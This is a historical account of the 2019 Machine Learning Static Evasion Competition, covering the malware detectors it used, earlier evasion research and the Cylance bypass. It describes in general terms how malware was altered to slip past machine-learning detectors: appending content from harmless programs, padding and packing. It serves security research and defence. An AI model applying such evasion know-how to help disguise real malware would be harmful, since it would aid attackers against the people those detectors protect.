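# The Founding of the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC)

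## Before the contest: machine-learning antivirus and early research on evading it, 2017 to July 2019

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) was a public contest in which participants altered working malware (malicious software) until machine-learning detectors no longer recognised it. Hyrum Anderson, technical director of data science at the security firm Endgame, and Zoltan Balazs of MRG Effitas, a company that tests antivirus products, devised it in 2018. They launched it in August 2019 at the hacking conference DEF CON with VMRay, a maker of sandboxes (isolated computer environments in which analysts run a file and record its behaviour). It was called the Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition that year. "Security" replaced "Static" in 2020, when the contest moved to Microsoft and the security firm CUJO AI.

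Before MLSEC began, some antivirus products had started using machine learning, and researchers, including some at Endgame, had studied how to defeat these products.

### How a static detector works

Traditional antivirus software relies heavily on signatures, which are strings of code or data unique to one piece of malware. As Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) explains, the vendor has to analyse each new file and send an update to every customer. A slightly changed copy can go undetected. Analysts also write looser rules by hand. Anderson's conference slides, *Bot vs. Bot* (2017), show one that flags any file smaller than 203 kilobytes that contains a certain Windows registry path more than three times. Machine learning replaces those two hand-picked cut-offs with a boundary that an algorithm fits to labelled examples,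 and it can weigh thousands of measurements instead of two. The boundary reflects what many malicious files have in common, so it can catch a file that no analyst has examined.

The detectors in this history are static, meaning they classify a file from its contents without running it. Dynamic detection runs the program and monitors its behavior. No static method can give the right answer for every possible program, but a static detector can stop malware before it runs. The files are in the Portable Executable (PE) format, the standard for Windows programs. A PE file starts with headers, which specify what kind of machine the program needs and where its parts are, followed by sections containing the code and data.

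In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) published a detector whose every step is open to inspection. A parser reads the file and extracts measurable features, such as its size, the timestamp in its header, the Windows functions it imports, the randomness of each section, how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, and how many web addresses it contains. The accompanying code turns these features into a list of 2,351 numbers. A model made of 100 small decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the numbers, then produces a combined score between 0 and 1. Files that score above a threshold count as malicious and the rest as harmless.

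Lowering the detection threshold catches more malware but also causes more false alarms. At a threshold of 0.871, Anderson and Roth's model caught about 93% of the malware in their test set and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of the harmless files, a share known as the false positive rate. A lower threshold raised detection above 98%, and the false positive rate rose towards 1%. The test set held 100,000 files of each kind, so the lower threshold caught some 5,000 more malicious files and produced about 900 more false alarms. On a real computer, nearly all files are harmless, so the same change would catch far less additional malware for the same number of false alarms. With ten malicious files among 100,000 harmless ones, it would catch on average half a malicious file more and still produce about 900 more false alarms.

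Vendors therefore tend to set thresholds high. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* that this helps attackers. If the threshold is 0.9, a file that scores 0.89 passes as harmless even though the model rates it as probably malicious. The attacker's task, called evasion, is to lower the score below the threshold while keeping the malware working.

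### Adversarial examples, in pictures and in programs

Researchers first studied this kind of attack on image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. Such altered inputs became known as adversarial examples. In the best-known case, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mistakes an altered copy, which looks the same to people, for a gibbon.

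The panda comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who also gave a quick recipe for making such pictures:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label and θ is the network's parameters. The loss, L, measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel makes the answer worse. Taking only the gradient's sign and multiplying it by a small number ε moves each pixel in that direction by the same small amount. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that this works because networks behave in a largely linear way, so thousands of changes, each too small to notice, add up to a large change in the output.

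The formula does not ensure that an altered program still works. A PE file is a sequence of bytes, much as an image is a sequence of pixels. But Endgame's post about the contest, *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, points out that an image with a slightly changed pixel is still an image, while changing a byte in a PE file may corrupt the file format or destroy the program's function. The byte might be part of an instruction, or of the address where Windows expects to find a section. Attackers trying to evade malware detectors therefore face a functionality constraint, which means that the altered file must load, run and do the same harm as the original.

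Detectors that work on features pose a further difficulty for attackers. An attacker may be able to calculate which of the 2,351 numbers to change, but there may be no working program that has the resulting list. Anderson and colleagues cite an attack on a detector of Android malware that succeeded in 50% to 84% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers behind that attack changed only the lists of features and never produced a malicious file, so their success rate is some evidence about the model but little evidence of what a criminal could do to it.

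How much the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's code and parameters and can, for many models, compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit files and see the detector's output. A score shows whether a change helped, while a verdict of only malicious or harmless gives much less information. Anderson and colleagues also describe a team that used scores to breed nearly 17,000 evasive variants from 500 malicious PDF documents and defeated both of its target detectors every time. The team ran the variants in a sandbox to confirm that they still behaved like the originals, which took a great deal of computing time.

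### Endgame's research, 2017 and 2018

Anderson worked on the hardest version of the problem, in which an attacker must get malicious Windows programs past a black-box model that returns only a verdict. He presented the first results in July 2017 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. "All machine learning models have blind spots. All of them," he told the trade publication Dark Reading in *Using AI to Break Detection Models*. He wanted defenders to find these blind spots before criminals did, and Endgame released its code so that other vendors could test their own models.

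The method was reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and reward. The agent receives a summary of a malicious file and picks one change from a fixed set. The changes affect the file's structure and descriptive data but should not alter its behaviour. The agent gets a reward if the detector classifies the altered file as harmless. Otherwise it gets nothing and tries again. Over thousands of rounds, the agent should learn which changes work on which files.

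The 2017 results were weak. *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2017), the white paper behind the talk, reported that the agent got 16% of 200 unseen files past what the paper called a "toy model", compared with 13% for random changes.

For the 2018 paper, the team attacked a better detector, trained on 100,000 files and set to catch about 90% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. They limited the agent to ten changes per file, partly because long runs of repeated changes would themselves be recognisable. They trained four agents on different kinds of malware and tested each on 200 held-out files, excluding any that the detector had already missed.

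| Malware | Evasion rate, trained agent | Evasion rate, random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, from the VirusShare collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a malware family) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

Each row covers at most 200 files, so one percentage point is about two files. The agent's widest lead, on ransomware, was roughly six files, even though the team had, for convenience, let it describe files by the same features the detector used. The table is weak evidence that the agent had learned much, but stronger evidence that the detector was vulnerable, since random changes could defeat it in up to a quarter of cases.

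Commercial antivirus engines showed a similar weakness. The team submitted altered files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. For the mixed malware, the median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 54 out of 65 to 26 after the agent's changes, and to 16 after random changes. The engines on VirusTotal are not vendors' complete products, as the team warned, so their customers may have been better protected than these results suggest.

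The team also tried to strengthen the detector by adding 1,543 evasive ransomware files to its training data and retraining it. When they repeated the attack, the evasion rate fell from 12% to 8%. Part of that gain may be spurious, because the software that altered the files left traces in them that a retrained detector could learn to spot. Anderson and colleagues cautioned other researchers about this.

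They had chosen changes that should meet the functionality constraint, but they had no independent check on the results. When they ran ten of the evasive files from the mixed set, only eight worked. Some malware breaks the rules of the PE format in ways that Windows tolerates, and a tool that rewrites the file by the rules can damage it. If the same share held throughout, the 24% in the table would fall to about 19%, though ten files are too few to tell.

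EMBER, which Endgame released in April 2018, addressed another obstacle, the lack of a large public dataset on which malware researchers could compare their models. Image researchers already had such datasets. Copyright prevents researchers from sharing most harmless programs, commercial services forbid users to share their data, and even an expert can take a long time to decide whether a file is malicious. Anderson and Roth avoided the legal problem by publishing features instead of files. Their dataset describes 1.1 million PE files, with 900,000 for training (split equally among malicious, harmless and unlabelled) and 200,000 for testing. They called it relatively "easy", since a file counted as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it, and as harmless only if none had. Detection rates measured on EMBER therefore somewhat overstate how well a detector works.

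The release included the tree-based model described above, also known as EMBER. Anderson and Roth compared it with MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes rather than a list of features. MalConv took ten days to train, compared with three hours for the tree-based model, and caught slightly less malware at a false positive rate of 0.1% (92.2% versus 93%). Versions of both models later served as targets in the contest. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to the release that covers 3.2 million files in six formats, including 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first.

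### The Cylance bypass of July 2019

Until the summer of 2019, most of this work concerned research models. On 18 July, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, two researchers at the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber, published an attack on a commercial product, BlackBerry Cylance's CylancePROTECT. BlackBerry Cylance marketed its machine-learning engine as an advance on signatures and said it could recognise malware that would not be written until years later.

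Ashkenazy and Zini bought a copy and took it apart to learn how it scored files, which gave them nearly white-box access. They found that the model gave great weight to features typical of certain harmless programs. Adding content from one such program to a malicious file was often enough to make the model classify the file as harmless. Nothing in the original program had to change, so the functionality constraint that had troubled Endgame hardly arose. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that the method worked on all ten of the most common malware samples of May 2019 and, at best, on 88.54% of a larger set of 384. The ransomware WannaCry went from −1,000 to 545 on Cylance's scale, which runs from −1,000 (malicious) to 1,000 (harmless).

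Ashkenazy told Vice that Cylance had biased its model in favour of the kind of program he exploited because it had been wrongly flagging such programs as malware. If he was right, an attempt to reduce false positives made the evasion possible.

The company replied within three days. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed that the technique could get past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, but denied that the bypass was universal. According to a notice reproduced in Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*, the fix added checks for tampering, made the model detect when some features weighed too heavily, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

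"Universal" was too strong a word for a method that failed on more than a tenth of the larger sample. Cylance's narrower description is also open to question, because Skylight Cyber had also run altered malware on virtual machines protected by the product, and no other component stopped it. Cylance's notice urged customers to switch on memory protection and script control as well, so the outcome may have depended on how customers had configured the product.

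On 1 August, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, released an outside assessment of the attack. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives Skylight Cyber's success rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's internal tests as 50%, and adds that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published version of the attack but doubted that it would stop similar ones, because CERT/CC saw the flaw as one instance of a weakness common to machine-learning systems, for which "we do not expect an easy solution". It advised vendors to keep signatures and hand-written rules alongside their models. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on Cylance's home edition. Cylance had told Skylight Cyber that the business edition was fixed, but Skylight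 Cyber could not verify this.

Ashkenazy said that Cylance "really wasn't the story". He told SearchSecurity, for its article *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, that he had wanted to test the idea of relying on machine learning alone. He suspected that the same process, though probably not the identical method, would work against other products built around machine learning, and he named DeepInstinct and Endgame as companies whose products might be vulnerable.

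## October 2018 to August 2019: how the contest was planned, announced and justified

By the time Skylight Cyber published its attack on Cylance in July 2019, Anderson and Balazs had spent almost nine months preparing a public contest to attack the same kind of detector. Balazs later told the story from the antivirus tester's side in *Machine learning evasion contest*, a light-hearted MRG Effitas post.

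### Planning the contest

In late October 2018, Balazs spoke about MRG Effitas's research at a meeting on how to test antivirus products fairly. He doesn't name the event or the country, only describing an island and a city with geysers, glaciers and volcanoes around it. It was almost certainly the member meeting of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body that has worked since 2008 to make such tests more reliable. In a diary entry posted on 2 November, AMTSO (2018) mentions "our recent member meeting in Iceland". The subject also fits, since Balazs recalls talk of "standards, procedures and templates", and members had approved a version of AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2018) on 24 October. Balazs was already working with AMTSO. That autumn, *MRG Effitas Test Plan for Q4 2018 360 Degree Assessment and Certification*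 (Balazs, Hawes and Jeffreys, 2018) set out how his company would run one of its product tests under AMTSO's standards.

After the talk, Anderson, whom Balazs already knew, came up to him and proposed a contest in evading machine-learning detectors. Balazs loved the idea. Anderson's team at Endgame could provide the models, and they could look for malware samples together. MRG Effitas could host the samples and build a website where contestants would submit their altered files.

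The organisers still needed a way to enforce the functionality constraint. Balazs had good contacts at VMRay, whose sandbox could check every submission, and he asked them for help.

By 26 December Balazs was studying how to connect a website to VMRay's system. In February a colleague showed him a suitable web framework, which he had to learn as he went. In March the organisers decided to announce the contest at DEF CON 27 in August. Parts of the site worked by May, but Balazs was still finishing it in July and made his last changes just before he left for the airport. He appears to have written most of the site himself.

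These dates support the claim in Endgame's blog post that the contest was "unrelated" to the Cylance bypass. Skylight Cyber published its attack about four months after the organisers had chosen their launch event, so the attack cannot have prompted the contest. The dates come from one organiser's recollection, but Endgame's earlier research is publicly documented and also suggests that the contest had a separate origin. The post traces the contest to work that began "many years ago", which somewhat overstates the work's age, since Anderson first presented results in July 2017.

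The bypass and the contest concerned the same weakness, and Endgame had a reason to keep them separate, because Ashkenazy had named it as a company whose product might also be vulnerable. Others connected them anyway, including ESET, a rival antivirus vendor. Its article *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* discusses the bypass to introduce the contest and treats both as lessons in the limits of machine learning.

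### The organisers

Anderson was Endgame's chief scientist by the time the contest launched. According to USENIX's *Hyrum Anderson*, he had a doctorate in electrical engineering, had done research at two US government-funded laboratories and at the security firms Mandiant and FireEye, and had co-founded a conference on applied machine learning in information security. He therefore knew both communities he hoped the contest would bring together.

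His employer, Endgame, started in 2008 by finding and selling zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can exploit and that the maker does not yet know about. Fortune (2016) reported that a new chief executive took over at the end of 2012 and began turning the company into a seller of defensive software. By 2019 its main product was endpoint protection software, which guards individual computers, and its customers included the US military. The product's anti-malware engine, MalwareScore, was a static machine-learning detector, like the models Endgame supplied for the contest.

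Balazs was chief technology officer of MRG Effitas. InfoconDB's *Zoltán Balázs* lists seven years of earlier IT security work for the financial industry and one of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms, and a program he wrote to test malware-analysis sandboxes. MRG Effitas sold assessments of security products. It brought experience in handling live malware and judging detectors to the contest, and although it worked for security vendors, it had no detector of its own to promote.

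VMRay grew out of research at the Ruhr University in Bochum, Germany, where its founders, Carsten Willems and Ralf Hund, completed their doctorates in 2013. Its sandbox observes a program from the hypervisor, the layer of software that runs a virtual machine, rather than from inside the machine. This matters because some malware does nothing if it detects signs that an analyst is watching, and a contest judge could then mistake a working file for a broken one.

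### The launch at DEF CON

The organisers announced the contest in the AI Village, the part of DEF CON devoted to AI and security. AI Village credits the data scientist Sven Cattell with founding it in 2018. He worked at some point on malware models at Elastic, the software company that acquired Endgame in October 2019. In a press release, Endgame (2018) described itself as one of the village's founding organisers and promised real discussion instead of "marketing hype around AI". Its researchers spoke at the first village and exhibited EMBER there.

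The contest launched on Friday 9 August 2019. AI Village's programme lists a half-hour session by Anderson and Ryan Kovar at 4.30 that afternoon, called "Competitions in Infosec/ML". Handelman (2020) later shared the recording in *DEF CON 27, Artificial Intelligence Village*. Balazs remembers an excited audience, drawn partly by the novelty of the challenge and partly by the prize, an expensive graphics card. The weekend's programme included talks on malware, medical scans, face recognition and faked video, so it was a reasonable place to look for people who knew how to fool image classifiers.

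Endgame's press release of the same day (Endgame, 2019) called the event the "Machine Learning Static Evasion Contest", while the company's blog post used "Competition" instead of "Contest". Both names have the initials MLSEC. "Static" referred to the detectors, which examined files without running them. VMRay's sandbox ran each file only to check that it still worked, and malicious behaviour there counted in the contestant's favour. A product that also monitors running programs might have stopped many of the same files. Microsoft's *Machine learning security evasion competition 2020 invites researchers to defend and attack* (2020) announced the next contest under the new name, but still described the first as a white-box attack on static models.

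The release describes contestants evading "two different machine learning models", but the blog post names three, and the organisers' abstract for AI Village's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020* confirms that the contest used three. The release's writer may have counted kinds of model, since two of the three had an identical structure, or Endgame may have added one late.

The contest soon got some attention outside the security field. On 12 August Clark told readers of *Import AI*, his newsletter on AI research, how to enter. He expected such contests to produce "valuable evidence" about the strengths and weaknesses of machine-learning security systems, and thought this evidence would help people forecast how those systems might affect society. He described the task slightly inaccurately as designing malware, when contestants would be altering samples that the organisers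 gave them.

### What the organisers hoped to achieve

Anderson wanted to interest people who had been attacking image classifiers. In the release, he hoped to introduce them to "a threat model that is more common in traditional information security". A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Endgame wrote in its post that malware was "mathematically inconvenient" compared with images, and that academics needed to hear this. The white-box format suited these newcomers because they could attack the neural networks among the targets with the gradient methods they already used on images. They would then learn firsthand how easily changing a byte breaks a program.

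Balazs said in the release that "very little research has been published" on evading machine-learning malware detectors. That is fair compared with the research on images, but Anderson's 2018 paper had described earlier attacks on detectors of Android malware and malicious PDFs.

The organisers also wanted to expose weaknesses in detectors. Anderson said contestants could reveal "weaknesses or oversights" in current anti-malware products. The contest was poorly suited to revealing these directly, because its targets were research models, and Endgame's post warned that none was "production-worthy". An evasion would therefore suggest a weakness in a type of model, and someone would still have to check whether any product shared it.

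The contest was also meant to make methods public. The release referred to "openness and transparency", and the winner had to publish a blog post explaining the method to collect the prize, though the rule did not require anyone else to publish. The organisers would receive every contestant's altered files, so they stood to learn more from the contest than the public did.

Finally, Endgame argued that defenders benefit from knowing which changes an attacker can make without breaking the malware, because they can then prepare their models for those changes. Its own evidence was modest, since retraining a detector on evasive ransomware in 2018 had made the detector only somewhat harder to evade. Endgame also conceded in its post that real attackers more often edit a program's source code, or change how they compile it, than alter the finished file.

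That concession fits poorly with the release's promise of "a realistic challenge". Contestants had full access to the detectors but only the finished malware, whereas criminals who write malware have its source code and can seldom see inside the detector. The contestants' position was closer to Skylight Cyber's when it attacked Cylance, but the contest left out the attacker whom defenders most often face. Endgame accordingly limited its claim in the post to a hope that defenders would anticipate "some part" of what attackers might do.

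### Should a security vendor sponsor evasion?

A similar contest had caused an argument at DEF CON in 2008, when the organisers of the unofficial Race to Zero invited hackers to alter virus samples until antivirus products no longer detected them. ABC News' *Security Vendors Slam Defcon Virus Contest* reported that vendors attacked the idea at once. Paul Ferguson of Trend Micro said it would "do more harm than good". Roger Thompson of AVG said that vendors already had to process some 30,000 samples a day and did not need more. In Virus Bulletin's *Almost half of users think virus-writing contests are a good idea* (2008), Graham Cluley of Sophos said that writing new malware teaches nobody how to write better antivirus software, and that entries might get loose.

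Visitors to Virus Bulletin's website were less critical than the vendors. Of more than 1,000 who answered a poll, 46% called such contests a useful way of highlighting problems with antivirus products, 12% thought them harmless fun, and 35% disapproved. The respondents chose themselves, so the poll is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thought, but it shows that the vendors' view was far from universal.

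Race to Zero's organisers replied that they wanted to show that antivirus software alone is not a complete defence, and that they would delete the new samples afterwards. *The Race to Zero*, a post by the security firm Secureworks that Sophos now hosts, sided with the organisers on the main points. It argued that researchers can learn from making malware in a controlled setting, and that criminals would learn nothing because they already used specialised tools to get past antivirus products. Because criminals used these tools, it also doubted that samples altered by hand represented real malware.

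Endgame, a vendor, was among the sponsors in 2019. In its post, it acknowledged that "some may question" why it would encourage people to evade endpoint protection when its own MalwareScore was a static machine-learning engine. It answered that there is "no security by obscurity", meaning that a defence should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. On this view, evasion methods exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and defenders are better off knowing about them. Endgame added that an attacker with enough time can get round any single component, whether or not it uses machine learning, so a product should have several layers of defence.

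The Cylance bypass had just given strong support to the argument against obscurity, since keeping the model secret had not protected it. But the case for publishing a flaw usually assumes that the vendor can then fix it, and CERT/CC expected no easy solution to the weakness behind the bypass. A published evasion method could therefore stay useful to attackers for a long time. Less skilled attackers would gain the most, because they could not have found the method themselves.

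Layered defence is sound advice, and after the contest Balazs also recommended combining machine learning with signatures and behaviour monitoring. He said that attackers could still get past this combination and that it would probably cause more false alarms. Skylight Cyber had found, on machines protected by Cylance, that the extra layers do not always help. If beating one layer matters as little as Endgame suggested, a contest in beating one layer is also a weaker test of how well customers are protected.

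The 2019 contest was easier to defend than Race to Zero on immediate harm, because entries had only to beat open research models, whereas a successful entry in 2008 would have got past products that people were using. Thompson's figure of 30,000 new samples a day also weakens his own conclusion, because a contest would add very little to that total. However, the 2019 organisers did give contestants working malware. Contestants had to register before downloading it, but Balazs let them sign in with a Google account. His stated reasons are convenience and stopping people from registering twice to get round upload limits, and he does not mention any check on who they were.

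All three firms also had something to gain. The release advertised Endgame's "military-grade" protection, VMRay's "evasion resistant" sandbox and MRG Effitas's expertise in testing, and its press contact worked for Endgame's public relations agency. Endgame's post ended by praising machine learning as far less brittle than signatures, which was also a selling point for Endgame's product. None of this refutes the argument for open testing, and since 2017 Endgame had been publishing code and data that its competitors could use. But the company applied the principle selectively. It invited the public to attack EMBER and two other open models, but did not include MalwareScore, the engine its customers relied on.

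## August to October 2019: the rules, faults and results of the first contest

### How an entry worked

Contestants registered on a website that Balazs had built, then downloaded 50 working malware samples. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, a team of contestants mostly from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, sorted the samples into 21 families in *Shallow Security* (2019). Five belonged to Emotet, which steals banking details. Others were ransomware, worms, or programs that let an attacker control a computer and watch its owner through the webcam. The team inferred from this variety that the organisers wanted contestants to need several approaches.

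Contestants did most of the work on their own computers. Endgame's code repository contained three trained models with their parameters and a short program for running them on any file. A contestant could alter a sample, see which models still flagged it, and repeat this as often as needed before uploading anything.

The contestant then uploaded the altered file, which could be no larger than 5 MB, to MRG Effitas's website. VMRay's sandbox ran it, and the file counted only if it produced the same indicators of compromise (IoCs) as the original. IoCs are recorded traces of malicious behaviour, such as the files a program creates or the servers it contacts.

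Each file earned one point for every model it evaded, provided it still behaved like the original. With 50 files and three models, the maximum score was 150 points. Two of the models had the same structure, so a contestant who found a way past that design on every file would have 100 points.

The first contestant to reach the highest score would win the graphics card, an Nvidia Titan RTX, on condition of publishing the method.

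### The three models

Endgame trained all three models on the 2018 edition of EMBER, its dataset of Windows files. One of the models, also called EMBER, was an updated version of Anderson and Roth's feature-based decision trees, built with the program LightGBM.

MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes, replaces each byte with eight numbers from a table learned during training. It then applies 128 filters to each 500-byte stretch of the file, and each filter responds to a particular kind of pattern. It keeps only each filter's strongest response across the whole file, and a final stage combines these responses into a verdict.

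MalConv's design doesn't distinguish the bytes a computer will execute from those it won't, so content that does nothing can still affect the verdict. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) compares this to adding pixels outside the visible frame of a picture, where a person would never see them but a network that takes the whole image file as input would still process them.

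Their remedy was the third model, non-negative MalConv, which has the same structure but no negative weights. They explained the idea with a simpler classifier, which labels a file malicious when

w · x ≥ |b|

Here x records which features the file has, w gives each feature's weight, and b is a negative constant that sets the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4 and a file has two suspicious features with weights of 3 and 2. Its total is 5, so the classifier flags it. An ordinary classifier might give a harmless-looking feature a weight of −2, and an attacker could add that feature to bring the total down to 3. If no weight can be negative, adding a feature can only raise the total or leave it unchanged.

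To train such a model, the researchers reset any negative weight to zero after each step. In their tests, attackers who could only add content to malware almost never succeeded. The researchers expected the model to be less accurate because it could no longer use evidence that a file was harmless. They also acknowledged that an attacker could still rewrite the program or disguise its contents.

### Thresholds and false alarms

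Endgame adjusted the models' thresholds so that each model detected all 50 original samples. Otherwise, contestants could have earned points for unaltered files. But each threshold then had to be low enough to catch the model's lowest-scoring sample, so every harmless file that scored higher than that sample became a false alarm.

Endgame gave rough false positive rates in its announcement. Ceschin and colleagues measured the rates on a clean installation of Windows, using 448 programs (EXEs) and 2,422 DLLs (libraries of code that programs share).

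| Model | Endgame's figure | Windows EXEs | Windows DLLs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | over 50% | 71.21% | 56.40% |
| Non-negative MalConv | over 50% | 87.72% | 80.55% |
| EMBER | under 0.5% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Non-negative MalConv therefore flagged 393 of the 448 programs that came with Windows, too many false alarms for customers to tolerate. The EMBER model flagged none of them, which agrees with Endgame's figure, although Windows' own files are probably among the easiest harmless files to recognise.

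The gap between the two designs is surprising, because MalConv had done almost as well as the EMBER model on Anderson and Roth's test set. The most likely explanation is that the networks gave a few of the 50 contest samples very low scores, which brought their thresholds down.

Low thresholds also made the networks harder to evade. An altered file had to score below the threshold to get past non-negative MalConv, and only about one in eight of Windows' own programs did so. Vendors usually set thresholds high, which helps attackers, but the contest set them low for these two networks.

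### Three weeks of repairs

Balazs had left for the United States believing the whole system worked. When he got home to Budapest, contestants were already complaining on the contest's Slack channel. He writes in his MRG Effitas post that the system needed about three weeks and sixty code changes before it "more or less" worked. In the meantime it rejected working files, accepted broken ones and stopped some people from uploading more. Some contestants thought they had the maximum score and learned days later that it was due to an error.

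Ceschin and colleagues say that the organisers reset the scoreboard many times because of problems with the sandbox. Contestants could not at first see the sandbox's logs, so they had little way to tell whether a rejected file was really broken. The Paraná team was better placed than most because its research group already had its own sandbox and could check each file before submitting it (SECRET, 2020).

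The faults affected the standings near the top. ESET reported that its chief product officer, Jakub Debski, had scored 133 points, and warned that the figure might change because of problems with the testing environment. He had 141 points before one of the resets. The final order may therefore have depended partly on who had time to resubmit files after each repair.

### Who won

At 15:25 UTC on 28 August, William Fleshman uploaded the last file he needed to reach 150 points. Another contestant did the same a few hours later. Balazs was probably still repairing the system then, since three weeks from his return would have ended around the start of September. He and Anderson took some days to confirm that Fleshman's solution was valid and declare him the winner.

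The first author of the 2018 paper that introduced non-negative MalConv is also called William Fleshman. Balazs does not connect the two, but the shared name and the narrow field make it very likely that they are the same person. If so, the winner defeated a defence he had helped to invent, and would have had a head start in understanding one of the three models, though everyone had access to its code and parameters.

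Balazs does not name the runner-up either. It was probably the Paraná team, which also evaded all three models with all 50 files. SECRET wrote in 2020 that the team was the second to do so and took second place. In the slides for a 2021 talk, *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning*, team members Ceschin and Botacin described the result as a draw for first place. Both descriptions fit a tie on points, but second place is more accurate because the rules gave the win to whoever reached the top score first.

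The contest stayed open for another eight weeks. It closed on 24 October, and the organisers took the website offline.

### Eleven contestants or dozens?

About 70 people registered, and by Balazs's count 11 of them evaded at least one model. Anderson, who had moved to Microsoft, described much greater success in a company post (Microsoft, 2020), writing that multiple researchers had beaten all three models and that "dozens" of others had "achieved high scores". The two accounts conflict, because nobody could score a point without evading a model. CUJO AI (2020), Balazs's new employer, repeated the claim about dozens but was quoting Anderson, so this is not independent confirmation.

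The number of altered files fits Balazs's 11 contestants better than Anderson's dozens, though it does not settle the matter. Ceschin and Botacin say that the organisers later provided 594 altered versions of the 50 samples, or about 12 for each sample. No file could earn more than 3 points, so a score of 100 required at least 34 working files, and two dozen people with that score would have produced at least 816. However, the organisers may have provided only a selection of the files, and one person may have submitted several versions of the same sample.

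Anderson may have counted people who beat the models on their own computers but never got a file through the sandbox check. Balazs may also have counted before the contest closed. His figure is safer to use because he ran the website and gives specific numbers.

Even 11 seems few, given that the organisers later said in the abstract of Hacktivity's *Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2020) that a general method for beating all three models was "not that hard" to find. Many of the 70 may have registered out of curiosity and never submitted anything, and others may have given up during the repairs. The sandbox check was another obstacle. Balazs notes that some of the contestants' changes stopped certain samples from working. Endgame's researchers had the same problem with two of their ten files in 2018.

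### What the results show about the models

Balazs describes the same broad classes of change as VMRay's *Risky Business Podcast 3 Approaches That Evade Static Machine Learning Detection*: adding meaningless data, adding content from harmless programs, and packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that it unpacks itself when it runs.

All three models had weaknesses that a determined contestant could exploit on every sample, and they were often wrong with high confidence. Ceschin and colleagues describe a remote-control program that the models first rated malicious with 75% to almost 100% confidence. After the team modified it, the models rated it harmless with 81% to almost 100% confidence, so it would have evaded detection even at a much lower threshold.

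The failure of non-negative MalConv matters most for research, because its designers had built it to resist added content. In the Paraná team's early tests, it held up better than ordinary MalConv against random data but failed against other additions. *Mal2GCN* (2021), a paper on a different malware detector, cites three further studies that defeated the model by adding content. The mathematical guarantee was sound for the simple classifier but did not carry over to the whole network. According to the paper, the guarantee holds only if adding to a file can never lower the numbers that the network works with, and MalConv's first stage, the table that turns bytes into lists of numbers, breaks this condition even if every entry is non-negative.

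The EMBER model withstood random data best and raised hardly any false alarms. The two networks failed even with thresholds that should have favoured them, so on this evidence the model using extracted features was the stronger detector. But the contest did not settle the choice between features and raw bytes. Holt and Raff (2024), in *Malware Bytes*, still count the "surprising effectiveness" of reading bytes directly among their laboratory's most significant findings. Raff co-wrote the 2018 paper on non-negative networks, so he has a stake in the approach, but he also knew its weaknesses well.

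The EMBER model had a different fault. It tended to classify files as malicious because they were packed. The model detected 67.23% of a set of unpacked malware, and 88.12% after Ceschin and colleagues packed the same programs with a common tool. When Balazs packed the Windows calculator, which is harmless, some commercial machine-learning engines on VirusTotal flagged it. Many legitimate programs are packed, so a model that relies on packing to identify malware will raise false alarms. It may also miss malware disguised in a less familiar way.

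Ceschin and colleagues concluded that Windows should refuse malformed files, that models should check whether malicious features are present instead of how often features occur, and that researchers should routinely test new detectors against altered malware. The last of these is the easiest to adopt, and the contest left behind a supply of test files. SECRET later added that files altered by the same method resemble one another, so a defender who has identified one can search for the rest.

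### Why the scores do not measure commercial products

The targets were only partly realistic, although Ceschin and colleagues called them real models and concluded that attackers could easily bypass them in real systems. Endgame had described the models as "naked", meaning that they lacked the lists of known good and bad files that accompany a model in a commercial product. It had trained them on comparatively small datasets, and two of the models raised false alarms on most of the harmless files they scanned. Contestants also had a copy of each model to practise on and faced no other layer of protection.

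A score of 150 therefore does not mean that a commercial product would have missed all 50 files, or that real criminals would find the task harder than the contestants did. ESET pointed out that attackers have many more methods than the contest allowed, and can look for flaws in the software around a model instead of attacking the model.

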